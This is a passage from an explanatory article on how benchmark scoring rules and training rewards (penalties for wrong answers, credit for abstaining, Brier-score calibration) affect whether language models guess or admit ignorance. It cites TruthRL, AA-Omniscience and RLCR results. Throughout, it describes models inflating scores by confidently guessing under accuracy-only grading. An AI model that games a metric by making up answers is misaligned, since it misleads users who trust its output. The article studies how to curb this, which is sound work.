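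The second column also shows that a penalty of 1 was enough to reward the method even when the models weren't told about the penalty. An open rubric lets the models adjust. When Claude Opus 4.5 was told that abstaining earned nothing, its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46. When GPT-5 was told that abstaining earned half credit, its score at *L* = 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

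However, the models didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the method, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

The experiment uses one set of questions and one rather crude method. It shows which system would score higher, but not whether developers would choose differently as a result. The method also fails to catch consistent guesses, such as "Sweden" inferred from Ekdahl's name both times.

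### Who uses penalties

Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests programming. The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains errors or hallucinations. A model may therefore still score higher by making something up than by saying "I don't know".

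They acknowledge several limits to their proposal. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model could learn to abstain correctly on open-rubric tests and still guess in ordinary conversation. A closed rubric with penalties suited to each question could test whether a model recognizes which errors matter, although people may disagree about the penalties. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, the notes from a lecture at MIT, Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) explain that a wrong birthday usually does little harm but could be dangerous if a hospital uses it to verify a patient's treatment. Grading every response as correct, incorrect or an abstention also leaves no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess Sweden".

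Some evaluators have adopted a fixed penalty, which avoids the argument over individual questions. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo report that Anthropic used a net score in 2026, with +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 0 for abstaining. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses the same values. It launched in November 2025 with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from tax to Python libraries.

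Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define its main score, the Omniscience Index, as

100 × (*c* − *i*)/*n*,

where *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *n* the number of questions. Partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero. The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't state the penalty, so the rubric is only partly open.

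At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, although it answered only 36% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-5 at its high setting. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, so its index was about −10. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest a penalty of 0.5 as a possible remedy. But this result is to be expected with a penalty of 1, since the other 33 models gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

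Scores have risen a great deal since then. By March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with a score of 33. In October 2026, the company released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed questions that had become too easy. The leaders on this version are Gemini 4 Carbon with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Most models score lower on it than on the old version, so comparing these figures with the launch results probably understates the improvement.

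The new standings also show that the ranking depends on the scoring rule. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, so its index of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions it didn't get right, which, with its index, implies that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Carbon scores higher than Fable only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point.

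Kalai and colleagues worried that tests of hallucination rarely reach the main leaderboards, but AA-Omniscience has. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how Artificial Analysis added it to its general Intelligence Index in version 4.0 and removed MMLU-Pro, one of the nine benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. According to Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, version 5.0 gives a weight of 10% to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% to the rate of avoiding hallucinations. Although accuracy counts for twice as much, some guesses still lower the total score. If a model gets half the questions right, gets a quarter wrong and abstains on the rest, an extra guess raises its score only if the chance of being right is above two thirds.

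### Does luck average out?

Plain accuracy rewards lucky guesses even on a long test, because adding questions reduces only the random variation in the score. Suppose a model guesses the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions, with a 10% chance of being right each time. It will get about 70 right, give or take eight, which adds about seven percentage points to its accuracy. If the test had 100,000 questions and the model guessed at the same rate, the typical deviation would shrink from 0.8 percentage points to less than 0.1, but guessing would still add about seven points.

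If two models guess equally often and equally well, the one that has learned more still scores higher. Guessing can distort the ranking when one model guesses and the other abstains. In the table, each guess has a 10% chance of being right.

| Model | Answers learned | Otherwise | Accuracy | Score with *L* = 1/9 | Score with *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | Guesses | 37% | 30% | −26% |
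| B | 35% | Guesses | 41.5% | 35% | −17% |
| C | 35% | Abstains | 35% | 35% | 35% |

Accuracy ranks A and B correctly but puts A above C, which knows more. A longer test would only make that mistake more certain.

With a penalty of 1/9, each model's score reflects what it has learned, because the penalty exactly cancels the average gain from guessing. In general, this penalty is *g*/(1 − *g*), where *g* is the success rate of a guess. The old SAT penalty worked the same way. But a tester rarely knows *g* for open questions, and *g* varies with the model and the kind of fact. With a penalty of 1, these guesses lower a model's score on average, so B scores far below C even though the two have learned equally much.

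Kalai and colleagues found the reversal when they tested o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, GPT-5-mini often abstained, and o4-mini's accuracy was 4.6 points higher. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 1.6 points higher. Both runs used more than 4,000 questions, so the reversal was not due to a short test.

A model that declines fewer questions can score higher on accuracy while giving more wrong answers. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* reports results for questions that models had to answer from memory. GPT-5 declined 13.3% of them and was right in 64.3% of the answers it gave, while OpenAI's o3 declined 1.9% and was right in 58.2%. Over all the questions, o3's accuracy was therefore about 57% and GPT-5's about 56%, but about 41% of o3's responses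 were wrong, compared with 31% of GPT-5's.

### Training models to abstain

Training the same model under two scoring rules can show whether a rule causes guessing, whereas comparing different models can't. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several responses to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable.

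Under the first rule, a correct answer earned 1 and anything else, including an abstention, earned −1. If every response to a question was either wrong or an abstention, they all got the same score, so the rule did not favor abstaining. Under the second rule, called TruthRL, an abstention earned 0. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, averaged over four sets of questions that it answered from memory.

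| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No credit for abstaining | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

This is good evidence that the scoring rule affects how much a model guesses. The version trained without credit for abstaining never abstained. Its share of correct answers was 5.7 percentage points higher than the TruthRL version's, but its share of wrong answers was 42.8 points higher, so only about one in eight of its additional answers was correct.

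Wei and colleagues also looked at difficult questions that almost none of the models they compared could answer, this time with retrieved documents. The TruthRL version abstained on 84.5% of them, while the other version was wrong on nearly all. These questions come close to testing what a model does when it lacks the knowledge, but they exclude most lucky guesses, because a question that several models guessed correctly would have been left out of the set.

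Changing the credit for abstaining moves the threshold. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention *r*, answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values on one of the sets, again with retrieved documents:

| Credit for abstaining | Confidence threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
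| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that more credit for abstaining leads to more abstentions and lower accuracy.

In another variant of TruthRL, Wei and colleagues tried to reward knowledge itself. Before training, they had the model answer each question 256 times and marked the question as unknown if every answer was wrong. During training, abstaining on an unknown question earned 1 and any answer earned −1, even a correct one. This rule is unusual in denying credit for a lucky guess. It did slightly worse than the simple rule, which they attribute to the model learning new things during training while the labels stayed the same. Most questions that are easy to guess would also be labeled as known, because one lucky answer in 256 attempts was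 enough.

Choosing a fixed penalty for training is harder than applying the formula. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes the basic method, which it calls Reinforced Hesitation, and suggests penalties from 1 for homework help to 100 for medical diagnosis, where the threshold is about 99%. But a model's chance of being right changes as it trains. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied a model that initially solved 70.1% of a set of school math problems, which makes the break-even penalty 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. With a penalty 25% higher, the model still answered 94% of the time, because its accuracy soon rose above the new threshold of 75%. With a penalty four times the break-even value, the threshold was 90%, but the model's accuracy reached only 77–80%, and it stopped answering altogether.

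A model trained with one penalty learns only one degree of caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) therefore proposes stating the confidence threshold in the prompt during training, as in an open rubric. It notes that an earlier attempt at this did not make the model behave differently at different thresholds.

### Stating a confidence instead of abstaining

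A model can also answer every question and give a confidence for each answer. The *Brier score*, which weather forecasters have long used, measures how good these confidences are. If a model gives an answer with confidence *q*, its Brier score is (*q* − *a*)², where *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

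Honest confidence isn't enough on its own. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model could answer every question wrongly, give each answer a confidence of 0%, and be perfectly calibrated. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine the two goals. Their training method, RLCR, gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score:

reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)².

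If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward works out to

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so the model gets the best expected score by stating that probability. The first term grows with *p*, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but 0.20 if it claims to be certain.

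This doesn't work with every rule for scoring confidence. With the logarithmic score, a model that gives an obviously wrong answer at 0% confidence has an expected reward of 0, while a model that reports 50% confidence in an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.19.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions with some of the necessary documents missing, and compared RLCR with training that rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% without it, but the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 without it. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the gaps were 0.21 and 0.46, so RLCR still helped but left the model poorly calibrated. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), uses the same combination of correctness and Brier score.

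Error penalties and the Brier score are closely related. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that averaging a penalty rule over many thresholds produces a rule that rewards honest confidence. The simplest case uses the open-rubric scores of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for abstaining. Suppose every threshold *t* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence *q* is above *t*. Its average score is

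*qa* + (1 − *q*²)/2,

which equals half of one plus the RLCR reward. A single stated confidence can therefore replace a whole series of open-rubric tests, with the user deciding afterward which answers to trust.

But RLCR encourages the model to label its guesses honestly, not to avoid guessing. A guess that has probability *p* of being correct, and is labeled with that probability, earns an expected reward of *p*². This is never negative, so answering is always at least as good for the model as abstaining, which earns zero. That suits users who read the percentages, but Kalai and colleagues suggest that withholding the answer may be better for users who ignore them.

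### A penalty for each claim

In a biography, a model can abstain by leaving a claim out. A tester could therefore give one point for each true claim, deduct *L* points for each false one, and give zero for each omission. The earlier example compared a biography of eight known claims about Ekdahl with a longer one that added 12 guesses, each with even odds of being true.

| Error penalty *L* | 8 known claims | With 12 guesses added (expected) |
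|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 14 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | −4 |

The threshold for adding a guess is always *L*/(1 + *L*), however accurate the rest of the biography is. A penalty per claim therefore removes the extra incentive to guess that factual precision gives to error-prone models.

Penalizing a whole biography for any false claim would be much harsher than penalizing each false claim separately. OpenAI's analysis can treat any response containing a falsehood as an error, though OpenAI adds that counting degrees of hallucination would be more natural. Suppose a biography has 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. All 20 will be true only 36% of the time, so a model that gains 1 point for an entirely true biography and loses 1 for any other should refuse to write it. If it instead gains 1 point for each true claim and loses 1 for each false one, it can expect 19 − 1 =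 18 points.

Scoring by claim could also let a model gain points by padding the text with trivial claims, so the tester would need to give these little or no weight, as CORE does. The tester also has to decide how to score claims that the reference source neither confirms nor contradicts. Scoring them zero lets the model guess freely about anything the source doesn't cover, but counting them as errors penalizes the model for true facts it learned elsewhere.

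If the model stated its confidence, it could keep its guesses and label them. Under the RLCR reward, each of the eight known claims earns 1 if the model is certain of it. Each of the 12 guesses has an expected reward of 0.25 if the model gives it a confidence of 50%, and 0 if the model states it as certain. The long biography's expected score is therefore 11 with honest labels and 8 without them. But a percentage after every claim would be tiresome to read, and OpenAI gives an example of how unnatural such statements can sound: "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." Words such as "probably" read better, but the tester then has to decide what probability each one stands for. The tester would also need to limit the number of claims, because a model loses nothing on average by adding hundreds of unlikely claims if it labels them honestly.

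### Confident guesses

All these rules depend on how likely an answer is to be right, and only the unusual TruthRL variant also depends on where the answer came from. Suppose a model can infer nationality from a name alone with the 81.7% accuracy that GPT-4.1-mini reached in Inoshita's experiment. With a penalty of *L* = 3, each such answer would earn an average of 0.817 − 3 × 0.183 = 0.27 points, so the penalty wouldn't deter guessing. A penalty of 9 would deter these guesses, but not guesses about the continent alone, which GPT-4.1-mini got right 91.3% of the time.

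Higher penalties also discourage answers that have grounds. A model that learned Ekdahl's birthplace from a single obituary might be only 70% sure of it, so at *L* = 3 it should abstain. A model that has never encountered her but is 80% sure from her name that she was born in Sweden should answer. If she was, it earns a full point for an accidentally true claim.

Calibration doesn't solve this problem either. A model that says "Sweden, 80%" whenever it sees a Swedish name is perfectly calibrated if 80% of those people were born there. Training with such scores could strengthen the habit, since rewarding a lucky answer makes similar answers more likely. To discourage it, testers would have to include enough people with misleading names to push the success rate of these guesses below the threshold, which at *L* = 3 means more than one person in four.
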